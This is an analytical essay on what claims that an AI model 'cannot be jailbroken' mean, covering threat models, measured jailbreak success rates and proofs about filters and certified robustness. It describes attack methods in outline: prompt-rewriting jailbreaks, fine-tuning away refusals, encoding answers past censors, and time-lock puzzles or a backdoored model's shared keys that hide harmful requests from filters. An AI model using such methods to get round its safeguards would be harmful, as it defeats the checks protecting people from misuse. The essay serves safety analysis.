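# Absolute and attacker-relative standards for claims that an AI model cannot do something

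## What "the model cannot do this" can mean

"This model cannot be jailbroken" is a claim about an AI language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer requests in ordinary language, and about its safeguards, the measures meant to keep people from misusing it. Developers train such models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. As further safeguards, they may add a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful, and they may monitor accounts for suspicious use. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model so that it gives help its safeguards should block.

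Someone who says "the model cannot do this" may be making an absolute claim, meaning that nobody could ever jailbreak the model, whatever their skill, resources or access. Or they may be making an attacker-relative claim, meaning that a particular kind of attacker, such as a member of the public with a chat window and a few hours to spend, is unlikely to succeed. Because the same words can express either claim, a listener may mistake one for the other and be badly wrong about how safe the model is.

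People use "cannot" in both senses in ordinary speech. A shop assistant who tells a customer that thieves can't cut a certain bicycle lock means that a thief with bolt cutters will probably give up, not that the lock would withstand an angle grinder in a workshop. A mathematician who says that nobody can write the square root of two as a fraction of whole numbers means that no one can ever do it, whatever tools they have.

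### The parts of a claim

Spelled out in full, an attacker-relative claim has this form: no attacker of type A, with access C and budget B, achieves goal G within time T with probability above p. In symbols, for every attacker *a* of type A:

Pr(*a* achieves G, given C, B and T) ≤ p

| Part of the claim | An attacker-relative example | The absolute claim |
|---|---|---|
| A, type of attacker | a novice with no experience of attacking AI systems | anyone |
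| C, access | the public chat window | any access at all |
| B, attack budget | ten attempts | unlimited |
| G, goal | detailed help with one request the safeguards should block | the same |
| T, time | one day | unlimited |
| p, highest tolerated probability | 5% | zero |

The attack budget can include money, computing power or skill as well as attempts. A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and budget they have.

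The absolute claim is the limiting case, in which A, C, B and T are unrestricted and p is zero. It must still specify a goal, because whether the claim is true can depend on the goal. For example, a model might withstand attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, but still help an attacker with one forbidden request.

Widening the class of attackers or lowering p makes a claim stronger, and the stronger claim implies all the weaker ones. So a single success by anyone refutes the absolute claim. That success does not refute the attacker-relative claim if the attacker had more access or a larger budget than the claim allowed, or if such successes are rare enough to stay under p. Developers also engage red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. No number of failed attacks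 by a red team can establish that nobody will ever succeed. Such failures can support a claim about attackers of a stated kind, provided the red team was at least as capable as those attackers and used adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the particular defence.

*SoK* (2026), a study of how well language models withstand jailbreaks, specifies the attackers it considers in a threat model. These include attackers who can only send requests and read answers, and attackers with full access to a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model, but the threat model leaves out fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. A good result under this threat model is therefore no evidence about an attacker who fine-tunes the model first.

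*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) uses a standard much closer to the absolute reading. It assumes that attackers have a large amount of computing power, in order to test whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break. It still distinguishes between levels of access, and it allows for defences whose practical security depends on a computation being difficult.

### One model, different verdicts

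In the attacker-relative example from the table, suppose for simplicity that each attempt by a novice independently has a one in a thousand chance of working. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For ten attempts this is about 1%, well under the 5% ceiling, so the claim is true. For ten thousand attempts it is above 99.99%, so the claim is false. For the same model, the claim is true up to 51 attempts and false from 52 onward.

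Treating attempts as independent is a simplification. Attackers learn from refusals, which would make the curve climb faster, and some requests may never get through, which would flatten it. The ceiling also applies to one attacker at a time. If a thousand novices each have a 1% chance, about ten should succeed, even though the claim is true of each novice.

An attacker limited to ten attempts can do more with access to the model's weights. They can run the model on a private machine, out of reach of account monitoring and any classifier the developer runs alongside it, and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. One attempt may then be enough. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so every attacker with the equipment to run and retrain it has this access from the start.

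Replacing the novice with an expert can have the same effect, even if both have the chat window and ten attempts, because the expert starts with methods that have worked on similar models.

Measurements on real models support this. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on ten small open-weight models, with up to ten queries per harmful request. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer within that limit. On Qwen3-4B, it was 98% for a method in which a second AI system rewrites the prompt after each refusal, 86% for ready-made prompt templates, and 36% for a method that uses the model's weights to search for an effective string of characters. Of these three methods, the claim that attackers succeed less than half the time against Qwen3-4B is true only for the string search.

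More access never leaves an attacker worse off, even though the method with the most access did worst. A person who holds the weights can also use the rewriting method. The extra access only adds options, some of which work poorly at this budget.

Which of two models is harder to jailbreak can also depend on the attack. The rewriting method succeeded less often against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training than against the original (75% vs. 98%), but the string search succeeded more often (67% vs. 36%).

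The unit used to measure the attacker's budget also needs care. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that a ten-query test gives the same score to a model that complies at once and a model that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Queries can also require very different amounts of computation. On another model, Qwen2.5 7B, the string search needed an average of about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, while the rewriting method needed about 39 trillion. The researchers therefore plot risk against computing effort. This matches the older practice in computer security of asking whether a break is feasible on a realistic budget, not merely whether it is possible. Their experiments stop at ten queries, so they give no figure for an attacker with ten thousand.

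### Why "can" shifts with context

The same ambiguity arises outside AI. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis wrote that an ape can't speak Finnish but that he could, because his larynx and nervous system allowed it. He also wrote that he couldn't speak Finnish, because he had never learnt it. Lewis held that both statements about himself were true. On his account, to say that something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and context determines which facts count. Fewer things count as possible when a speaker holds more facts fixed.

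Linguists have a similar, more general account. Angelika Kratzer, in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (1977), argued that a relative notion of possibility and necessity underlies both words, and defined "can" in terms of compatibility. *Modality and Language* (von Fintel 2006) explains that, on her view, such words have one skeletal meaning that context fills in, rather than many separate senses. Speakers can also fill it in explicitly, as when someone says that *according to the hospital regulations* visitors have to leave by six. A threat model does this for "cannot be jailbroken" by stating which facts about the attacker the speaker is holding fixed. The absolute reading holds none of them fixed.

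Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects to Lewis's definition on the grounds that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it, since the right sounds could come out by accident. A novice could likewise type, by luck, the exact words that defeat a safeguard. If "cannot" required a contradiction, hardly any limit on the attacker would make it true that the model cannot do something. The general form therefore needs a probability, and requires only that the chance of success be below a small ceiling.

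"Can" may also mean either that something could happen by luck or that someone has the ability to do it. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, imagine a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard but says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. She might hit it, but it isn't clearly true that she is able to. On their account, ability depends partly on knowing how to do the thing. Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility*, gives a similar example of someone who wants to open a safe without knowing the combination. They could turn the dial to the right numbers, but that hardly amounts to being able to open the safe. Similarly, a novice using a chat model can type any sentence but doesn't know which one would work. A claim that novices cannot get the model to do something can therefore become false without any change to the model, if an expert publishes the sentence.

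So both readings of "cannot" are ordinary English. A developer may mean "a novice with ten tries almost certainly won't", and a critic may mean "nobody, ever". Lewis wrote of his own case that a speaker may reasonably draw the line in either place, but should choose one. The mistake is to switch between them. A developer does this by advertising a model as unbreakable and then, after an expert breaks it, saying that the promise covered only ordinary users. A critic does it by using access to a model's weights to break it and then announcing that a claim about chat users was false.

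Which reading a safety decision needs depends on how much harm one success would do, how many people might try, and what they could achieve without the model; semantics can't decide it. Developers who want to argue the point in full write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They have to specify whether the argument covers a particular attacker or all attackers. The choice has large consequences. In the dispute over the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, its developer Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be cause for a recall, in a statement quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

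### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The model cannot do this" is ambiguous about what the model lacks, as well as about who is attacking. Suppose a visitor asks a museum guard for the alarm code and doesn't get it. The guard may never have known the code, may have forgotten it, or may know it but be under orders not to share it. The visitor can't tell these cases apart. The code may also be in a notebook in a locked office, in which case the worry is that someone will take the notebook.

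"The model cannot do this" can mean that *the ability is absent*, as with a person who never knew the code. An inability argument is an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the dangerous ability even without safeguards. Testing it requires elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training, since a model may do badly because the test was poor. Often the useful question is how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success above what other available tools give, which is called uplift. A model may know a good deal of chemistry and still provide little uplift to a chemist.

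The guard under orders corresponds to an ability that is *present but blocked*. Philosophers call a closely similar case masking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a crystal glass stuffed with packaging, which wouldn't break if struck but is still as fragile as before, as removing the packaging would show. Safeguards mask a model's abilities in the same way. To say that a model "cannot be jailbroken" is to claim that its safeguards will stay in place, and a jailbreak refutes that claim even though the model has learned nothing new.

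A claim that *the ability was removed* goes further. Unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it no longer holds certain knowledge, or no longer shows the effect of certain data. The standard challenge is a relearning attack, a brief fine-tuning that brings back knowledge the model was said to have lost. If a little training on loosely related text restores a whole subject, the knowledge was probably blocked rather than removed. The claim of removal is much easier to defend if restoring the subject takes as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it. Most cases will fall in between, and the claim should then state the amount of retraining as part of the attack budget.

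The locked notebook corresponds to a claim that *the model or its data cannot leave the system*. The concern is exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, usually the weights, from the system that holds it. A model's safeguards against harmful requests do not determine how well its server is guarded. Training data can also leak through the model's own answers, without a break-in.

All four claims have an absolute and an attacker-relative reading, and they also depend on one another. A developer who says that an ability is blocked usually assumes that the weights won't be stolen, because a thief can remove the refusal training and run the model without the classifier.

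## What can be proved about an unlimited attacker

An absolute claim needs a proof, because no number of failed attacks can establish it. Cryptographers have worked on such proofs since the 1940s, and they use "cannot be broken" in two precise senses.

### Perfect secrecy and concrete security

The stronger sense comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who published it in 1949. A cipher has perfect secrecy if an eavesdropper learns nothing about a message from its encrypted form. In symbols, for every message *m* and every encrypted text *c*:

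Pr(*m* | *c*) = Pr(*m*)

The probability that the message is *m*, given that the eavesdropper has seen *c*, is the same as it was before.

A cipher called the one-time pad achieves this. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Suppose the message is a single digit, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the key is a coin toss: on heads the sender swaps the digit, on tails they leave it alone. An eavesdropper who sees a 1 knows that the sender either meant "yes" and tossed tails, or meant "no" and tossed heads. Heads and tails were equally likely, so the 1 isn't evidence for either answer. If the eavesdropper thought "yes" was 70% likely beforehand, they should still think so, however fast their computer is.

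Even this proof is not fully absolute. It holds however much skill, time and computing power the attacker has, but only if they see nothing except the encrypted text and each key is used once. A thief who copies the key can read everything. If the sender uses a key twice, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted texts so that the key cancels out, which reveals where the messages differ. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Two people must therefore already share a key as long as the message they want to send, which makes the method impractical for most purposes.

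Everyday encryption is designed for concrete security instead. A system is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker running for time t succeeds with probability above ε. This is close to the general form of an attacker-relative claim.

The crudest attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key is to try one key after another. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tests 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Its chance of finding the key in a single year would be about one in ten trillion. If guessing were the best possible attack, users of the cipher could ignore an attacker with this machine.

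Nobody has proved that guessing is the best possible attack on the ciphers in common use. Concrete security limits the attacker's time but not their ingenuity, so it covers every program that finishes within time t, including programs that nobody has thought of yet. When someone discovers a faster attack, they show that the claim was already false.

### When a hardness assumption fails

Cryptographers usually give conditional proofs of security. They show that anyone who could break the system quickly could also solve some mathematical problem quickly, and then they assume that the problem is hard. The evidence for this hardness assumption is largely that many capable people have tried to solve the problem quickly and failed.

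The 3SUM problem shows how much that evidence is worth. The problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements that left the exponent at 2. Many researchers came to believe that no method could have a lower exponent. The blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reproduces a two-year-old note on the reasons for this belief. One reason was that lots of people had worked on 3SUM without success, and the note comments, "This is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting."

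The belief turned out to be wrong in October 2026, when Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) presented a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. They also lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm and verified the main results with Lean, software that checks proofs mechanically.

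The new algorithm refutes the 3SUM hypothesis as an absolute claim, but a claim about practical running time hardly changes. For a billion numbers, n² is 10¹⁸ and n^1.9992 is about 9.8 × 10¹⁷, a speed-up of a little under 2%. These formulas leave out constant factors, which could easily make the new method slower than the old one at this size.

But the exponent kept falling, and by 11 October Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, listed a computer-checked value of 1.962. For a billion numbers, that is a speed-up of about 2.2 times, again ignoring constant factors. This would have exceeded a twofold safety margin in a system whose security depended on 3SUM, but not a wide one.

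The history of the result also gives reason for caution about treating failed attacks as evidence. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried the same kind of approach with other algebraic identities, without success. The identity that worked dates from 1981. Refuting the assumption also refuted others. Researchers had argued that many problems were hard by proving that a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for 3SUM or for shortest routes. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that such a proof also shows how to turn a fast method for the supposedly harder problem into one for the original problem.

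Later that month, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

Everyday encryption doesn't rely on 3SUM, but AI models have found weaknesses in cryptography itself. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other applies to a version of the widely used AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time.

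*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that some of these results are easier to check than others. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A subtle speed-up like the one against AES can't be checked this way. A machine-checked proof can help, but human experts may still have to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly.

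Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rely on different mathematics.

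The companies also said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". So the absolute claim that nobody could break these systems faster than their designers expected was false from the start, even while no one knew how. The claim that a particular criminal gang couldn't do so may well have been true for years. That claim becomes less reliable as AI models improve, although the cipher hasn't changed.

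### Attacks that a proof leaves out

A correct proof can fail to cover a real attack because its description of the attacker leaves something out. Before October 2026, mathematicians had proved that 3SUM requires on the order of n² steps for methods that learn about the numbers only through simple comparisons involving up to three of them at a time. That theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the new algorithm, which does other things with the numbers.

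In computer security, the route a proof leaves out is often a side channel, which is information leaked by a device's physical operation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws. Suppose a lock checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and rejects it at the first wrong letter. There are 26⁸ possible passwords, or about 209 billion. But an attacker who can time each rejection precisely can find the letters one by one, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 tries. A proof that assumes a rejection reveals only that the password is wrong would be correct only for an attacker who can't time the rejections.

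### What researchers can certify about a model

Some proofs about machine-learning models hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The best developed concern image classifiers, which attackers can often fool by changing a picture so slightly that people don't notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for one defence, randomised smoothing, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

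The method works with any classifier. Given a picture, it adds random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and asks the classifier for a label. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the picture smaller than R can then alter the answer, where

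R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, so most of the copies still get the same label.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. No change smaller than 0.64 will alter the label, even if the attacker has the weights, knows the method and has unlimited computing power.

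But 0.64 is a small radius. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, which here run from 0 to 1. Raising each by 0.01 would brighten the picture too little for most people to notice, but the size of the change is about 3.9, six times the certified radius. The classifier may well still give the right label, but the proof doesn't cover a change that large.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of the pictures against changes smaller than 0.5. For the rest, the classifier was wrong or its certificate didn't reach that far. The certificates have a small chance of error because the method has to estimate p_A and p_B from samples, since nobody can compute them exactly. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the same mathematics to attacks, certifying that a smoothed classifier mislabels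 every picture within some distance of a doctored one.

The standard version treats changes in all directions alike. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions of other shapes, but someone still has to specify the region. For a chat model, it's hard to see what the region should be, because a person attempting a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to any particular prompt. Certified unlearning, which concerns removing data from a model, also gives guarantees under stated conditions.

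### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would extend proof to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three components. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may cover all inputs or put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

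To support this, they first point to the weakness of testing. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. An adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with under 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

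The main objection is that the proof is only as good as the world model. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk, said of the approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. The effect on the final guarantee is easy to calculate:

Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(harm, if the world model is right) + Pr(the world model is wrong)

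Suppose the verifier proves that the first term is below one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. The overall limit is then just over 1%, and proving that the first term is below one in a billion would barely lower it.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) is pessimistic about how small the second term could be, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to deduce what will happen. Dickson therefore advises extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, names Dickson's post and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the most substantive critiques.

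Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of the objection in their definition, which requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. They also note that testing relies on strong assumptions too, such as that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. That is fair, and critics can at least inspect the assumptions in a world model. But Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time directly on threat modelling, and this seems right for a general-purpose chat model. Its effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers, and nobody has a mathematical description of that. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal is more promising for a narrow system, such as a machine controller, where engineers already understand the physics of the machine.

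### Proofs that safeguards must fail

Other researchers have tried to prove that safeguards on language models must fail. Such a theorem would refute the absolute claim for every model it covered, without anyone having to test each one. It might not refute an attacker-relative claim, though, if it showed only that an attack exists and not that someone could find it with little effort.

**Behaviour that training makes rare.** Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of text from an ill-behaved source, P₋, and a well-behaved source, P₊:

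P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes α small, but the proof requires it to stay above zero. The two sources must also be different enough that, on average, each sentence from the ill-behaved source multiplies the odds that this source is writing by at least *e*^β. The ill-behaved source must also stay ill-behaved no matter what text comes before.

Under these assumptions, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. A language model continues text in keeping with what came before, so each sentence in the ill-behaved style makes more of the same likelier. If behaviour is scored from −1 to +1 and the ill-behaved source never averages above γ, a prompt of about this many sentences brings the model's average below γ + ε:

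(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

For models in the LLaMA family, the researchers estimate that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ln(1/α) = 20, which means α is about two in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. If further training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need seven. Generating a thousand answers each time and keeping the best-behaved one, instead of training further, would add only about 1.4 to the original 4.7.

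The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they may look. It assumes that the model contains a persistently ill-behaved source. Wolf and colleagues summarise the result as applying to any behaviour with a finite probability, but a small chance of one harmful sentence doesn't show that such a source exists. The theorem also assumes that no classifier screens the prompts. And the prompt has to be long enough, so a strict limit on its length could in theory protect a model.

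The proof constructs an attack prompt from text written by the ill-behaved source. Nobody can extract that source from a real model, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to imitate it. Prompts from the copy made the safety-trained chat model misbehave after about three sentences, close to the prediction. Finding such a prompt therefore takes little effort for someone who can fine-tune a similar model. However, the behaviours tested were attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are easier to elicit than accurate help with a weapon.

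**Censoring answers.** Developers can use a censor to screen the model's answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no censor that sees only the answers can work perfectly. They assume that the rule applies to meaning, so a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it. They also assume that the model can write its answer in any code the user describes, and that the censor doesn't know which codes the user knows.

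Any answer, even a remark about the weather, might therefore be a forbidden text written in code. A censor that must never let a forbidden text through would have to block every answer, and one that permits even one answer would have to permit them all.

This shows that a suitable code exists, but little about how hard it is to use. The attacker has to explain the code to the model, and a filter on prompts might catch the explanation. The model then has to apply the code without mistakes, which the researchers acknowledge language models often failed to do, though tools for running programs would help. The code in the proof also turns forbidden texts into permitted ones, and attackers often won't know which texts are permitted. The theorem no longer applies if the censor sees the prompt as well as the answer.

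Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem (1953) for prompts that contain programs. It implies that no procedure can correctly judge, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permissible. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about nearly every program people actually submit.

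They also consider a censor that permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". A user could still extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time if nothing blocked the requests. At eight digits per character, a text of 5,000 characters would take 40,000 requests. The absolute claim that the text can't get out is therefore false, but a provider that monitors its accounts would have 40,000 chances to notice the extraction. The researchers conclude that developers should treat the matter as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and monitoring.

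**Filters weaker than the model.** Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that screen prompts. Their main theorem assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internals. They consider this realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model could be used in its place and would itself need a safeguard. The filter must also let through a wide variety of innocent prompts.

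The remaining assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can make these puzzles quickly, but solving them takes a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel. The standard example is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. With n = 33, starting from 2 and squaring five times gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can instead raise 2 to the power 12, which also leaves a remainder of 4. This shortcut saves no work in this small example, but it replaces a trillion squarings with a few thousand steps when n is about 2,000 binary digits long.

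In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguises the result as an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it and can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The disguised prompt takes about as long to produce as an innocent one.

However, the theorem shows only that this works for at least one model. Ball and colleagues built that model to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds inside, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses tend to turn up in practice. In 2016 attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. People had regarded the flaw as a theoretical curiosity. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that a filter will work on every model, but estimating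 how much effort an attack on an existing model would take requires measurement.

A similar theorem covers filters on answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. It also relies on a specially built model and a specially built definition of which answers are harmful.

Two further theorems replace the assumption that the prompt filter is faster than the model with the assumption that the model cooperates with the attacker, as it might if someone had planted a backdoor in it. The model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that the attacker can use. Standard encryption then hides the harmful requests from any efficient filter. If the attacker needs to hide only one prompt and shares a long enough secret with the model, a one-time pad is enough. Shannon proved, without any hardness assumption, that a one-time pad hides the message however much computing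 power the filter has.

The other theorems by Ball and colleagues depend on hardness assumptions, which could prove false, as the one about 3SUM did. A quantum computer could break the squaring puzzle, though newer puzzles rely on a different problem that may be hard even for quantum computers. If time-lock puzzles do not exist, the proof that fast filters must fail would no longer hold, but developers would still have no proof that their filters work.

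## Threat models: which attacker companies and laws assume

Nobody has a proof that covers an ordinary chat model in everyday use, so a developer who claims that people can't misuse the model has to specify which people.

Researchers who studied attacks on image classifiers faced this problem before today's chat models existed. Many of them studied changes to a picture that were too small for people to notice, and it wasn't clear who would use such an attack. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) treated each kind of attack as a game with its own rules. They argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker that fit them. They called an honest attempt,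 even a rough outline, "the bare minimum", and didn't expect a complete analysis.

### Writing a threat model

Suppose a developer wants to claim that amateur criminals can't use its chat model to break into a hospital's computers.

The developer first has to specify the attacker's goal, which could be to get instructions out of the model or to break into the hospital's network. Breaking in is harder, because the instructions may be wrong and the hospital has its own defences. A claim that amateurs can't use the model to break in can therefore be true even if the model's safeguards sometimes fail. But to support that claim, the developer needs evidence of what amateurs manage to do with the model's answers, which a test of the safeguards alone doesn't provide.

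"Amateur" is also ambiguous, because the attack takes two skills, jailbreaking the model and breaking into a hospital network, and an attacker may have either one without the other. A teenager who jailbreaks chat models for fun, for example, may know nothing about hospital networks. The developer should specify how skilled the attacker is at each.

A threat model that limits an attacker's skill but not their money doesn't really describe amateurs. An amateur with $20,000 can hire an expert or buy a working jailbreak, and can open new accounts when the developer closes old ones.

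More time usually helps the attacker, who can try more things and wait for other people to publish new methods. It also gives the developer longer to notice the attempts and repair the safeguards. A claim about what an attacker can do in a year therefore depends partly on how good the developer's monitoring is.

The most limited form of access is a chat window. A programming interface lets the attacker's own software send perhaps thousands of requests, and often gives more control over the model's instructions. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines. An attacker could use this to train away refusals, but the developer can inspect the training examples and keep its classifiers running. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune and run the model without either precaution.

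The developer must also decide how much to assume the attacker knows about the defence. Cryptographers usually assume the attacker knows everything about a system except the key, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in the nineteenth century. If a classifier works only because outsiders don't know what it detects, the claim should state that condition, since a former employee could reveal the secret and a patient attacker could work it out.

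Finally, attackers may share what they find. Suppose that a thousand amateurs each have a one in a thousand chance of finding a jailbreak. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, an average of one will succeed. If they post them on a forum where all the others can copy them, there is a 63% chance that all thousand will have a jailbreak. The expected number of successful attackers then rises to about 632, unless the developer fixes the weakness first.

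A complete claim might be that a person with no hacking or jailbreaking experience, given $500, a month, the model's chat window and anything posted on public forums, is at most one percentage point more likely to break into a hospital's network than they would be without the model. This is specific enough to test, unlike "criminals can't misuse it".

### The attackers in company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Such a framework can describe both the attacker the model might help and the attacker the safeguards have to stop, and these need not be the same person.

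**Anthropic.** In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain and use such weapons, with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

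For models at this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers argue convincingly that neither their products nor stolen weights would significantly raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by "individual users and relatively small teams". This limits the group's size but not its skill, so it includes a microbiology professor working alone. The safeguards should also be hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", so a jailbreak that works for one afternoon wouldn't show that a developer had fallen short.

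The threshold for novel weapons concerns a stronger attacker. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, to develop a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. Once a model reaches this threshold, even well-funded and well-staffed attackers should be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak models".

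The widest threat model applies to AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. Here Anthropic includes users backed by leading states and malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the company's own chief executive. Even so, it recommends only that such people be unlikely to succeed reliably, which falls short of an absolute claim. Anthropic makes an exception for developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime, who wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

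These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them on its own. For known weapons, it plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the system it built to block help with such weapons, and to keep looking for jailbreaks through red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). It expects to meet the recommendation continuously but says it can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". That seems a fair description of the problem, and it means the policy doesn't support the claim that the model "cannot be jailbroken".

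OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assumes similar attackers in its biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches the High level if it meaningfully helps novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. It reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself with the right equipment.

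OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices relative to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is important because if developers compared each new model with whatever else was on the market at the time, every model might add very little while the total help available to a novice became enormous.

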